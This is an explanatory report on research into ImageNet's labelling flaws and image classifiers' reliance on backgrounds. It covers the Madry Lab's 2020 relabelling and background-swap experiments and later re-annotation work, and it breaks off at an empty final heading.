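# The Madry Lab's Research on ImageNet Dataset Bias and Spurious Features

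## How ImageNet was built and why its biases matter

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that computer vision researchers use to train and compare image classifiers. This report concerns the 1,000-class version from the 2012 edition of the yearly ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC). It has about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images, each with exactly one label. In May and June 2020, Aleksander Madry's group at MIT posted three papers about what a good score on this dataset means, including what in the pictures a high-scoring classifier has learned to use.

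The lab's three papers use different kinds of evidence. For *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) paid people to relabel 10,000 validation images, letting them choose between classes. For *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of their backgrounds, recombined the pieces and recorded how classifiers' answers changed. For the third, *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) used new human measurements and a statistical model to investigate why models did much worse on ImageNet-v2. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) had built that test set for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by repeating ImageNet's collection procedure with new images. Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and Madry worked on all three of the lab's papers, and Dimitris Tsipras and Shibani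 Santurkar worked on the first and third. Kai Xiao led the second, and Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley joined for the third.

### What a classifier is and what its score counts

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers. It takes in pixel values and outputs a score for each of the 1,000 classes; the class with the highest score is its first guess. Training starts with the adjustable numbers set more or less at random. A program feeds in labelled images, computes a loss (a quantity that is large when the labelled class gets a low score), and changes every adjustable number slightly in the direction that shrinks the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times, without anyone specifying what each class looks like. The network that won the 2012 challenge had 60 million adjustable numbers, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng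 and colleagues, 2014).

Researchers then test the classifier on images that played no part in the training. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the first guess equals the ImageNet label. Top-5 accuracy is more lenient: an answer counts as right if the label is anywhere among the five highest-scoring classes. Russakovsky and colleagues, who ran the challenge, wanted the lenient measure because they could afford only one label per image. A photograph with the label "strawberry" may also show an apple, and an algorithm has no way of knowing which fruit to name. If image $i$ has the label $C_i$ and the algorithm returns $c_{i1},\dots,c_{i5}$, the top-5 error over $N$ images is

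$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{j} d(c_{ij},C_i),$$

where $d$ is 0 for a match and 1 otherwise. Top-1 error keeps only $j=1$. For a sense of scale, Tsipras and colleagues list AlexNet, the 2012 design, at 56.5% top-1 and 79.1% top-5, and EfficientNet-B7, the best model they tested, at 84.6% and 97.0%. Both measures take the ImageNet label as the truth, so it matters a good deal where that label came from.

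### From a dictionary entry to a labelled image

*ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) began with WordNet, a database of English that groups synonyms into sets and arranges the sets in a hierarchy (a husky is a working dog, and a working dog is a dog). WordNet has around 80,000 noun sets. The challenge organisers later picked 1,000 of them such that no class was an ancestor of another, so the list has no general "dog" class alongside "whippet". In 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, which brought the number of breeds to 120.

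Deng and colleagues then collected pictures for each class by sending its WordNet synonyms to several image search engines. The engines capped the results at between a few hundred and a thousand, so the team added words from the parent class ("whippet dog", "whippet greyhound") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave more than 10,000 candidates per class on average, but most were useless because image search at the time was only about 10% accurate. This step has large consequences because it gives each picture a label before any person has looked at it. A picture returned for the query "whippet" enters the pool as a proposed whippet, and people then decide only whether to keep it or throw it away.

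ImageNet's builders used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to check the candidate images for each class. Each worker saw the definition of the class, a link to Wikipedia and a grid of images, and had to select every image that contained an object of the class. Tsipras and colleagues call this the CONTAINS task. Their reconstruction of it shows 48 images under the question "Which of these images contain at least one object of type" and a class name, such as "Lhasa or Lhasa apso". The builders told workers to select images regardless of clutter, occlusion or the number of objects in the scene, because they wanted varied pictures.

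Several workers judged each image, and Deng and colleagues included it only if it received "a convincing majority" of the votes. The number of votes needed depended on the class. At least ten people voted on an initial sample of images from each class, and the team used those votes to estimate how much to trust any given pattern of answers. Two yes votes out of two gave 97% confidence for "cat" but only 83% for "Burmese cat". Workers then voted on the remaining images until the confidence reached a preset level.

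This procedure depends on the share of annotators who say that an image contains the class shown to them, which Recht and colleagues later called the image's selection frequency. If nine out of ten annotators tick a picture under "throne", its selection frequency is 0.9. A high value suggests an easily recognisable example, while a low one suggests a confusing picture or a wrong label. Because only a limited number of people judge each image, the measured value is a noisy estimate of what a very large crowd would have answered.

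By its builders' own checks, the procedure worked very well. Deng and colleagues report 99.7% precision over 80 randomly chosen classes, and Russakovsky and colleagues found 5 errors in 1,500 test images they checked by hand. Tsipras and colleagues raise an objection compatible with both figures, which is that workers never chose between classes and did not even know what the other classes were. A picture of a whippet on a sofa would be accepted as a whippet, or as a sofa if the search for that class had returned it. The class list also includes 24 breeds of terrier, and a non-expert shown the wrong breed for a label will quite likely accept it, so the search engine's mistakes tend to remain after the workers vote. Later checks do not help much if the checkers also look at one proposed label at a time.

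### The benchmark and the task behind it

ImageNet is a benchmark, a fixed test that stands in for the real task of recognising objects wherever they turn up. Hardly anyone needs to sort web photographs into its particular 1,000 classes. Judging a model's performance on the real task from its test score takes two inferences. The first is from the test images to all the other images that the same collection procedure could have produced, and ordinary statistics can handle it. Recht and colleagues calculate that with 10,000 test images, sampling chance moves the measured accuracy by at most about one percentage point, at 95% confidence. This assumes that nobody has tuned the model on those same images, which in practice people do. The second inference is from that procedure's images to the world, and it has no confidence interval.

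Nor does the training objective help with the second inference. The group had set out why a year earlier, in a simplified model of a task with two classes. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, write the label as $y=+1$ or $y=-1$ and define a feature as any function $f$ from images to numbers, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. How furry an image looks would be a feature. They call $f$ useful if its average product with the label, $\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]$, is above zero. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight $w_f$, adds the results and a constant $b$, and answers with the sign of the total. The simplest loss for such a classifier is

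$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[y\Big(b+\sum_f w_f f(x)\Big)\Big] = -b\,\mathbb{E}[y]-\sum_f w_f\,\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)].$$

Each feature enters the right-hand side only through its correlation with the label. Putting more weight on any positively correlated feature lowers the loss, whether the feature tracks the animal's legs or the lawn behind it. Real networks use other losses and learn the features along with the weights, but their objectives don't separate legitimate correlations from illegitimate ones either.

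Suppose half the photographs in a dataset show a cow, and grass appears in 90% of the cow pictures but only 10% of the others. The rule "grass means cow" is then right 90% of the time, on the training images and on any test images from the same source, even though it ignores the cow itself. On a beach with no grass, the same rule misses every cow. Grass is a *spurious feature* here, meaning a property of the image that predicts the label in the dataset but is not part of the object named, so the link may fail elsewhere. The move from pasture to beach is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it is used on later. A spurious feature can still be useful, since cows do stand on grass, people use context too, and the rule is decent evidence for a classifier that will only see Alpine meadows.

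The cow example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), in which Beery, Van Horn and Perona showed a few such photographs to a commercial recognition system. The system labeled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water and seashore but no animal. A few photographs are weak evidence, and the paper's more useful experiment used camera traps, which are fixed cameras that fire when something warm or moving passes. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on images from some locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on other images from those locations and on images from new ones. The error rate was 19.1% at the familiar locations and 41.0% at the new ones. Cropping every image to a box around the animal reduced these rates to 8.1% and 19.6%. Removing most of the scenery therefore helped at both, but the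 error rate at new locations was still more than double the rate at familiar ones. Background probably accounts for part of the problem, and lighting and camera angle are likely candidates for some of the rest. *WildIng* (2026) still uses the *Terra Incognita* images to test how wildlife classifiers perform under a change of region.

### Dataset bias before 2020

Researchers were concerned about dataset bias before deep learning became widespread. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a simple classifier to tell which of twelve well-known image collections a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing, although most of the collections were supposed to sample the same visual world. They also trained a car classifier on ImageNet and tested it on five other datasets. Its average precision (a 0-to-100 score for ranking the right images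 first) fell from 57.4 on ImageNet to a mean of 34.4 on the others. For "person", however, the score rose from 20.7 to 33.9, largely because two of the other datasets were much easier. A change in score between two test sets therefore depends on both the model's weaknesses and the difficulty of the images. Four years later, with deep networks in wide use, *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) still described the problem as open.

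Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, tested how well a network could predict ImageNet labels without seeing the object. They blacked out the box around each object and trained AlexNet on the rest of the image. It reached 14.4% top-1 accuracy, compared with 0.1% for guessing. With the classes merged into 127 broader ones, the network scored 41.7% on backgrounds and human volunteers scored 18.4%. On the objects alone, the humans scored 81.3% and the network 75.3%. The black box still reveals the object's size and proportions, so some of the 14.4% may not come from the scenery. Normal classifiers also may not use all the background signal available to them. An AlexNet trained on whole images scored only 3.8% on the same backgrounds, though the unfamiliar black boxes may have lowered its accuracy.

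Bias can also involve features of the object itself. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When people named either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard network, chose it 22.1% of the time. The same architecture chose the shape 81% of the time after training on a version of ImageNet in which each picture had the style of a random painting, which suggests that the main cause is the data rather than the network design. Texture is not a spurious feature in the sense above, because it is a real property of the object, though one that people rely on less than the standard network does. Research on the subject continues, for example in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias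 in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026).

In the group's own 2019 paper, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image imperceptibly until a standard classifier assigned it to a different class, then labelled the image with that class. A dog misclassified as a cat was labelled "cat", so the whole dataset looked mislabelled to a person. A new network trained on it still did well on ordinary, correctly labelled test images, so the alterations must have contained patterns that really do predict the classes. Researchers dispute whether these patterns should be called "features". *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many are entangled with patterns people do recognise, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) rejects the description. In 2020 the group turned to backgrounds and second objects in the frame, which are easier to study because people can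 see them, name them and cut them out.

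## Human annotation studies of the ImageNet labels

To study images that contain more than one object, the MIT group needed to know everything each photograph shows. Tsipras and colleagues randomly selected 10,000 images to relabel, 10 from each class. Annotators without training cannot keep 1,000 classes in mind when choosing between them, so much of the design is about narrowing the options to a handful per image without losing the right one.

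### From 1,000 classes to a shortlist

For every image, the team took the five highest-scoring classes from each of ten networks, ranging from AlexNet to EfficientNet-B7, and added the ImageNet label. Because the networks' predictions often overlapped, this gave about 14 potential labels per image. The team then ran the CONTAINS task on all of them. Nine annotators saw each grid of images. At least five images in a grid were controls that already had the label being tested, and the team discarded about a tenth of the completed grids because the annotators had missed too many controls.

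The annotators' answers gave a selection frequency for each potential label of each image. An image's shortlist always included its ImageNet label, any label that at least half the annotators had ticked, and any label with at least one tick that was far from the ImageNet label in WordNet, since such a label might name a different object. The team cut most of the longer shortlists to six labels.

The second stage, the CLASSIFY task, covered the 6,761 images for which another label was a strong alternative to the ImageNet label. Nine annotators saw each image with its shortlist of labels. They picked one label for every distinct object, guessing if necessary, and then identified the main object. "Car" and "car wheel" counted as two objects because both labels can be true at once. A majority vote determined the number of objects and the main label. Annotators could still use different names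 for the same object, so the team grouped the labels afterwards. If one person answered "Scotch terrier" and "soccer ball" and another answered "toy terrier" and "soccer ball", the team treated the two terrier labels as one object.

### What the annotators saw

The annotators found objects from two or more ImageNet classes in 2,156 of the 10,000 images, or 21.6%. Some of these objects appear together by chance, but some classes regularly occur together, such as suit and tie, or space bar and keyboard, so the choice of classes guaranteed some multi-object images. In 650 of the multi-object images (30%), most annotators chose a main object that did not match the ImageNet label.

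Images of a single object had a different problem. In the CONTAINS task, annotators ticked some other label at least as often as the ImageNet label for nearly 40% of all images. They sometimes accepted as many as 10 classes for what they later agreed was one object. When annotators saw the options side by side, they selected far fewer labels for the main object. Much of the confusion therefore comes from asking about one class at a time, as ImageNet's builders did. (Measured selection frequencies have a bias of their own, but the result hardly changed when the team used five annotators instead of nine.)

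Annotators had particular trouble with certain pairs of classes, such as "rifle" and "assault rifle", and accepted both labels for images of either. The task materials made some pairs harder to distinguish, since one class is called "maillot" and another "maillot, tank suit", and the Wikipedia links for "laptop computer" and "notebook computer" overlapped. Models can still separate some of the confusable pairs, probably because the original image searches returned distinct images for each name. On other pairs, even the best models scored below 40%, and none did much better than chance at telling the two classes apart. If the searches mixed up the images and the workers couldn't sort them out, the two classes may contain the same kinds of image. A future model that did separate them would be suspect, because it might have picked up on some trace of how the images were collected.

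### What extra labels do to model scores

Top-1 accuracy was roughly 10 percentage points lower on multi-object images for every model the group tested. The drop nearly vanished when they counted an answer as correct if it named any object in the image. So the models mostly recognised objects in these images as well as in others, but were marked wrong for naming an object other than the labelled one. The challenge organisers used top-5 accuracy to address this problem, but it also accepts many answers that confuse one class with another for a single object. Among newer models, only about 20% of the answers that were wrong under top-1 scoring but correct under top-5 involved two distinct objects.

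The group then had people judge the predictions directly. For the best models, annotators accepted the predicted label almost as often as the ImageNet label, both as something present in the image and as its main object. This could mean that the models are nearly as good as the labels, or that the annotators can no longer tell the difference. Annotators who can't distinguish two breeds of terrier, for example, can't judge whether a model has become better at distinguishing them. This second possibility is serious because the annotators' own choice of main object matched the ImageNet label on only about 80% of images, even though that label was always on their shortlist, while EfficientNet-B7 matched it on 84.6% of the full validation set.

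### The pickelhaube and the uniform

Tsipras and colleagues also claim that models exploit quirks of the dataset. Their evidence is the 650 images where the annotators' choice of main object differs from the ImageNet label. For example, ImageNet has classes for both "pickelhaube", a spiked Prussian helmet, and "military uniform". In photographs from the pickelhaube class, annotators agree that the helmet is there but tend to name the uniform as the main object, while models still predict "pickelhaube". Across the 650 images, models match the ImageNet label much more often than they would by picking one of the objects present at random. The group concludes that models must rely on features people don't find salient, and that these features may not generalise.

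The comparison does show that the models have learned something about the labels beyond which objects are present. But it may be something fairly harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two classes have equally many images, that 90% of pickelhaube images also show a uniform, and that 2% of uniform images also show a pickelhaube. Then

$$P(\text{label is pickelhaube}\mid\text{both are visible})=\frac{0.90}{0.90+0.02}\approx 0.98.$$

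A model that recognises both the pickelhaube and the uniform perfectly, and has learned which one the search query tended to name, will answer "pickelhaube" for nearly every photograph containing both. That answer is correct and doesn't depend on the background. Another model might use the uniform as evidence for the helmet. It would give the same answers on these photographs, but it would also label a bareheaded soldier "pickelhaube". Only the second model relies on a spurious feature in the worrying sense. Distinguishing the two would require erasing the helmet from the images, or counting how often models answer "pickelhaube" for uniforms without one. Tsipras and colleagues report neither test.

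Within weeks, a Google team made a similar argument in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020). The team produced new labels, called ReaL, for the whole validation set, using six models to propose labels. It kept the ImageNet label where all the models agreed with it. For the remaining 24,889 images, five raters saw up to eight proposed labels at once and answered yes, no or maybe to each. The team then considered an "unbiased oracle" that picks a valid ReaL label at random. Against the original labels, the oracle would score 29.9% on the "desktop computer" class, because most of those pictures also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Noisy Student, one of the strongest models at the time, scored 71.1%. The strongest models also beat the oracle across a set of 253 classes with ambiguous labels, and the team concluded that a significant part of recent progress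 came from exploiting biases in the labelling.

The desktop computer is a poor example of recent progress, since the 2014 network VGG-16 already scored 60.0% on it. "Muzzle" is a better example, since VGG-16 scored 55.0%, the oracle 73.8% and Noisy Student 100%. The pickelhaube objection applies here too. A photograph captioned "desktop computer" probably shows the whole machine, and framing is a reasonable clue to a picture's subject.

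The trend across models gives Beyer and colleagues stronger evidence. Among the less accurate half of their models, each extra point of ImageNet accuracy came with 0.86 points on ReaL, compared with only 0.51 among the more accurate half. Two models' predictions matched the new labels slightly more often than the original labels did (about 90.5% against 90.0%), although one of these models, BiT-L, had helped to propose the candidate labels. The team also used BiT-L to remove about 10% of the training images as probably mislabelled. Together with a loss that allows several labels per image, this raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on the original labels from 75.9% to 78.5% after a very long training run, so noisy labels had evidently been limiting its accuracy.

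### How far to trust the new labels

The MIT annotations have two weaknesses. The annotators were not experts, and they could choose only the ImageNet label or labels that an ImageNet-trained model had suggested, so an unlabeled object that no model ranked in its top five could not be counted. Suggestions can also bias annotators. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports that crowd workers tended to switch from the original label to the model's suggestion in cases where experts rejected both.

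The effect of the annotators' lack of expertise can now be estimated. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) released their annotators' answers in *Fine-grained annotations for the ImageNet validation set*. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), a group at the Czech Technical University in Prague, compared those answers with their own in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, for which they relabelled all 50,000 validation images to make a set called ReImageNet. They found 1,327 images where the MIT annotations give a single label that differs from ImageNet's. The answers of GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model that accepts images, matched the MIT label on 29% of these images and the ReImageNet label on 58%. Many of the MIT group's apparent corrections were therefore probably mistakes, which affects the 80% figure above more than the count of multi-object images.

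Volkov and colleagues used a different method from the 2020 teams. They trained seven annotators in-house and gave them the classes in 97 groups of related classes. The annotators looked through the images before deciding what each class meant, because the names are often misleading. The "tiger cat" class, for example, contains tabby cats, oncillas and tigers. They then drew a box around every object that stands out at first glance. They found that about 12% of the ImageNet labels were wrong, including those of the 3.8% of images that show no ImageNet class. For 33.3% of the images, more than one label is valid.

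These annotators weren't species experts either, they also saw model predictions, and a second round of checking is still under way. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared ReImageNet with ReaL and found that they agree on whether the ImageNet label is right for 86% of images. They disagree on the other 14%, which is more than the 12% that ReImageNet counts as mislabelled. The 12% is the best current estimate of the share of mislabelled images, but it is still uncertain which images those are.

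### Why the multi-label rates differ

Published estimates of the share of ImageNet images with several valid labels range from 11.0% to 33.3%. One of these estimates comes from a set of 20,000 images that Shankar and colleagues labelled in 2020. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) describes this set in its study of the mistakes that models still make.

| Labels | Images counted | Several labels | What an annotation could record |
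|---|---|---|---|
| *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* | 5,440 that an algorithm flagged as suspect | 597 (11.0%) | ImageNet label, one alternative, both or neither |
| Beyer and colleagues | 50,000 | 7,443 (14.9%) | Any of the proposed labels, for about half the images |
| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | 3,657 (18.3%) | All valid labels |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 | 2,156 (21.6%) | One label per distinct object, from a shortlist |
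| Volkov and colleagues | 50,000 | 16,666 (33.3%) | Every class that fits each noticeable object |

The lowest figure isn't an estimate for ImageNet as a whole, because it covers only suspect images and allows only one alternative label. Beyer and colleagues' own figure for ReaL, about 29%, is likewise a share of only the images they sent to raters.

ReImageNet also allows several labels for one object, so a woollen cardigan is both "cardigan" and "wool". This accounts for little of the gap. In 912 of the 16,666 images, the extra labels all belong to a single object, and excluding those images lowers the multi-label rate only to 31.5%. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from annotators looking more closely. The team first told annotators to mark every visible object, but relaxed this rule after finding that the results depended on how far each person zoomed in. There may be no single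 true multi-label rate, since the rate varies with how closely annotators look.

### Errors in the test sets built on ImageNet

Many later test sets reuse ImageNet's images or its class list. Volkov and colleagues estimated the label errors in these sets using the images on which two quite different models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, give the same answer. The shared answer differs from the corrected labels on 4.74% of such images in ImageNet, and from the given labels on 11.15% of them in ImageNet-v2. The team attributes the excess, about 436 of ImageNet-v2's 10,000 images, to wrong labels. They call this a lower bound, but that holds only if the two models are no more likely to share a mistake on the new images than on ImageNet's, which is doubtful for test sets designed to be difficult.

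Guo studied a more direct way for label errors to build up, which occurs when benchmarks keep only the images that strong models get wrong. These benchmarks tend to collect mislabeled images, because a correct prediction counts as a mistake when the label is wrong. Of the ImageNet validation images that 66 classifiers all misclassify, 61% have a wrong label, compared with 11.1% overall. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, could not classify correctly in any of 324 zoomed crops. About half of its images come from ImageNet, and for 32% of those, none of the labels the benchmark accepts is correct.

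When Guo counted only the classes the annotators had found as correct, the best model's accuracy on images that contain an ImageNet class rose just from 64.3% to 65.3%. The model gained credit for 26% of its former errors but lost credit for 13% of its former successes, because in those cases it had matched a label for something that isn't in the picture.

### Have models learned ImageNet's mistakes?

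That loss is relevant to the concern, raised in 2020, that rising scores partly reflect a better fit to ImageNet's own labels. ReImageNet allows a broader check because it includes both models that learned from those labels and models that mostly did not. EVA-02 is a top-scoring classifier trained on ImageNet. GPT-5.4 generates a free-form name for the object, and software then finds the closest class name. On the 48,114 images with at least one valid class, the new labels raise GPT-5.4's score from 72.54% to 77.64%, but EVA-02's only from 91.33% to 91.38%.

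Part of this difference arises because the new scoring accepts any valid label, which helps a model that names a valid object other than the one in the ImageNet label. EVA-02 had already learned from the training set which object ImageNet labels tend to name, so it had less to gain. But EVA-02 also gave answers that the new annotators had rejected. It matched the old labels on about 43,940 images, and the annotators kept the ImageNet label on at most 42,570 of those. The other 1,370 or so must be among the 4,150 images where the annotators found a valid class but rejected the ImageNet label, so EVA-02 gave the rejected answer on at least about a third of those images.

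Some of those rejections will be mistakes, and some of the rejected labels are natural confusions, such as a sidewinder labeled as a Saharan horned viper. Even so, the rejections give decent support for the worry. They do not show that developers tuned their models on the validation images, because a model could also learn the errors from the training labels, which came from the same searches and the same kind of workers.

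The gains of models like GPT-5.4 under the new labels are unlikely to come only from annotators seeing such models' predictions in the second round of checking. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the same group, relabelled 625 classes and found the same pattern before annotators saw GPT-4o's answers, with GPT-4o gaining 6.0 points and EVA-02 losing 0.1. The researchers then showed annotators GPT-4o's answers on images where the first round had rejected the ImageNet label. Annotators adopted its answer or added it to their own in about half of the disputed cases, so these models can help people relabel images but can't yet replace them.

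Even with these gains, GPT-5.4 is still almost 14 points behind EVA-02 as an ImageNet classifier. The size of the gap depends partly on how the question is asked. Kisel and colleagues tested GPT-4o on a sample of 625 images, scored with the original labels. It was right 99.6% of the time when choosing between the ImageNet label and three random classes, 90.7% when the three alternatives were easily confused classes, and 74.7% when choosing from all 1,000 classes.

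EVA-02's lead over SigLIP2-g, which was trained on image-text pairs, is less robust. Volkov and colleagues cut out 38,628 crops, each containing exactly one annotated object and as much background as possible without touching another object's bounding box. EVA-02 fell from 91.4% on whole images to 77.8% on the crops, while SigLIP2-g fell from 89.0% to 78.9% and overtook it. On tight crops around every object, EVA-02 scored 58.0% and SigLIP2-g 71.4%. EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet, seems to depend more on how ImageNet photographs present their subjects. But cropping removes background, enlarges the object and tests the models on minor objects that the original labels rarely named, so measuring the effect of the background alone requires images in which only the background changes.

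## Controlled experiments with image backgrounds

Xiao and colleagues built a dataset of cut-and-paste images, called ImageNet-9, to change only the background. It groups 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each broad class has 5,045 training images and 450 test images. They used broad classes because too few ImageNet images come with a bounding box, a rectangle marking the object's location.

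A bounding box also contains some background in its corners, so for the versions that needed a cleaner outline, the team used GrabCut, an algorithm that estimates which pixels inside the box belong to the object. They checked the test images by hand and removed those with very bad cutouts or with a second animal visible outside the box.

| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged |
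| Only-BG-B | Black box | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | Box filled with copies of a strip of background | Unchanged |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Unchanged |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From an image of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From an image of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From an image of the next class in a fixed order |

The team could have filled the holes in Only-BG-T with a neural network, but the network might have learned that insects sit on flowers and added an insect back into the image.

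### The background gap

A model may do worse on pasted images for reasons unrelated to the new background, such as rough edges or traces of the old scenery around the cutout. Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand both have these flaws, but only in Mixed-Same does the background still fit the object's class. Xiao and colleagues therefore define the background gap as

$$\text{BG-gap} = \text{accuracy on Mixed-Same} - \text{accuracy on Mixed-Rand}.$$

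They measured it for models pre-trained on the whole of ImageNet and for models trained only on the nine classes. The second group learned from IN-9L, a training set about four times as large as ImageNet-9's because it includes images without boxes. The results for ResNet-50, in percent, were:

| Test images | Pre-trained on ImageNet | Trained on IN-9L |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Only-BG-T | 17.8 | 43.6 |
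| Mixed-Same | 82.3 | 89.9 |
| Mixed-Rand | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| BG-gap | 6.0 | 14.3 |

The pre-trained model's accuracy was 19.9 points lower on Mixed-Rand than on the original images and 13.9 points lower on Mixed-Same, leaving a gap of 6.0 points between the two. Without Mixed-Same as a control, the effect of the background would have looked more than three times as large. The control may overcorrect a little, because the classes are so broad that a penguin can be placed in a rainforest and still count as having a bird's background. Across all the models compared, the gap was 6 to 14 points after pre-training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points after training on IN-9L.

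### How much the background tells a model

Models trained only on backgrounds correctly classified 42% to 49% of the original images, compared with 11% for guessing. As in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, some of the signal in the background-only images comes from the size of the hole left by the removed object. A model trained only on objects against black backgrounds scored about 23% on these images.

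The team also looked at individual images, using a ResNet-50 trained on the smaller set. For about 35% of the test images, this model classified the original photograph correctly but misclassified the same object on a random background. Xiao and colleagues describe these as images for which the model requires the background. The 35% figure is probably too high, because the count has no same-class control. The model's accuracy fell 32.4 points, from 86.0% on original images to 53.6% on Mixed-Rand, but it also fell 12.2 points on Mixed-Same, where the new backgrounds came from the same class.

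Backgrounds rarely misled the model in unmodified photographs. In about 3% of cases, it assigned the same wrong label to the full image and to the background alone, but recognised the object when the background was changed. This low rate is unsurprising because the test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs.

### Adversarially chosen backgrounds

The paper's best-known figure comes from a worst-case search. For each cutout, the team looked for a background from another class that would make an IN-9L-trained model name the background's class instead of the object's, and found at least one for 87.5% of the cutouts. (Xiao and colleagues round this to 88% in the version published at the ICLR conference in 2021.) The IN-9L-trained ResNet-50 was still right on 75.6% of images with random backgrounds, so changing the background does not usually fool it. Some backgrounds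 mislead the model far more often than others. The most effective insect background made it answer "insect" for 52% of non-insect objects, and at least one insect background did so for 67% of them.

A search like this produces different test images for every model, so it can't be used to compare models. In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) looked for a single hard test instead. Li took eight kinds of object, such as cars and cats, and eight kinds of background, such as grass and sea, from the COCO photo collection. Using 20 ImageNet classifiers, Li found the one-to-one pairing of objects and backgrounds that gave the lowest accuracy, then tested it on 20 other classifiers with new photographs.

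Li also used a different control for pasting, putting each object back onto its own photograph. Fourteen of the 20 test classifiers gave almost the same number of correct answers after this. Their mean accuracy was 50.3% over random assignments and 43.7% on the hardest one, so a bad background chosen for a whole category does much less harm than one chosen for a single image and model. Much of the drop came from airplanes in front of buildings and trucks on the sea. Trucks at sea are odd, but 37% of COCO's airplane photographs contain a building, so a background can be difficult without being unusual.

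### Why better models are harder to mislead

More accurate models were better at classifying images from the background alone, and less dependent on having the right background. The least accurate of the five pre-trained models that Xiao and colleagues list scored 67.9% on ImageNet and 15.7% on Only-BG-T, with a BG-gap of 13.6 points. The most accurate scored 80.0% and 20.6%, with a gap of 7.8 points.

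These two trends are compatible if the model weighs the background against the object. Suppose a bird is pasted onto an underwater scene. Let $o$ be how strongly the object favours "bird" over "fish", and $b$ how strongly the scene favours "fish" over "bird". If the model adds up the evidence, it answers "bird" when $o > b$. With invented numbers, a weak model might have $o=1$ and $b=1.5$ and answer "fish", while a better model might have $o=4$ and $b=2$ and answer "bird". The better model extracts more evidence from the scene, so it would be more confident in "fish" if the bird were missing, but it also extracts enough evidence from the bird to outweigh the scene.

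Later results fit this account. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, erased the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs and filled the holes with plausible scenery. Six representative models still predicted the missing object's class, from 1,000 options, for 13.3% of the pictures on average. That is well above the 3.8% that Zhu and colleagues reported for an AlexNet trained on whole images, though the two tests hid the objects differently. In Li's experiment, classifiers with higher ImageNet accuracy generally lost less accuracy on the hardest assignment (a rank correlation of −0.80).

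### Training models to ignore the background

Training on Mixed-Rand, where the backgrounds carry no information about the class, nearly removes the gap between accuracy on Mixed-Same and on Mixed-Rand. The resulting model scored 71.3% on Mixed-Same and 71.5% on Mixed-Rand, but only 73.2% on original images, compared with 86.0% for a model trained on the originals.

Most of the 12.7-point loss seems to come from training on cut-and-paste images. A model trained on Mixed-Same, whose images are also cut and pasted but have backgrounds that predict the class, scored only 75.0% on the original images. Ignoring the background may therefore account for only about two points of the loss.

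The opposite experiment was to train a model on Mixed-Next, where each object appears on a background from the next class. That model scored 78.1% on Mixed-Next but 48.5% on Mixed-Same, because it had learned to associate each class with the next class's backgrounds and was misled by backgrounds from the object's own class.

None of the other remedies the group tried worked nearly as well:

- Training on 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones, with the same images, reduced the gap by 2.3 points, to 13.3.
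- Varying the amount of training data hardly changed the gap in an experiment designed to test this. However, the gap was 20.2 points for the ResNet-50 trained on the smaller set and 14.3 for the one trained on IN-9L, so more data may help more than the group concluded.
- Adversarial training, which exposes a model to small worst-case changes in the pixels, did not help.

The group could not explain why pre-training on all of ImageNet gave a gap as small as 6.0 points.

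More recent methods are designed to keep the benefit of Mixed-Rand without its crude images. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) uses one neural network to find the object and another to fill the hole left by removing it, then recombines objects and backgrounds at random for training. The resulting images should look more natural than those made with GrabCut and tiling, but this approach reintroduces the risk that the second network will fill the hole with clues about the missing object.

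*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) instead works on CLIP's internal representation of an image, which it treats as roughly the sum of an object part and a background part. Making the representation insensitive to the background raised worst-group accuracy by 30 points on one vehicle task. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the combination of class and background that the classifier handles worst. The change also made the model worse at recognising backgrounds.

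### Is using the background a mistake?

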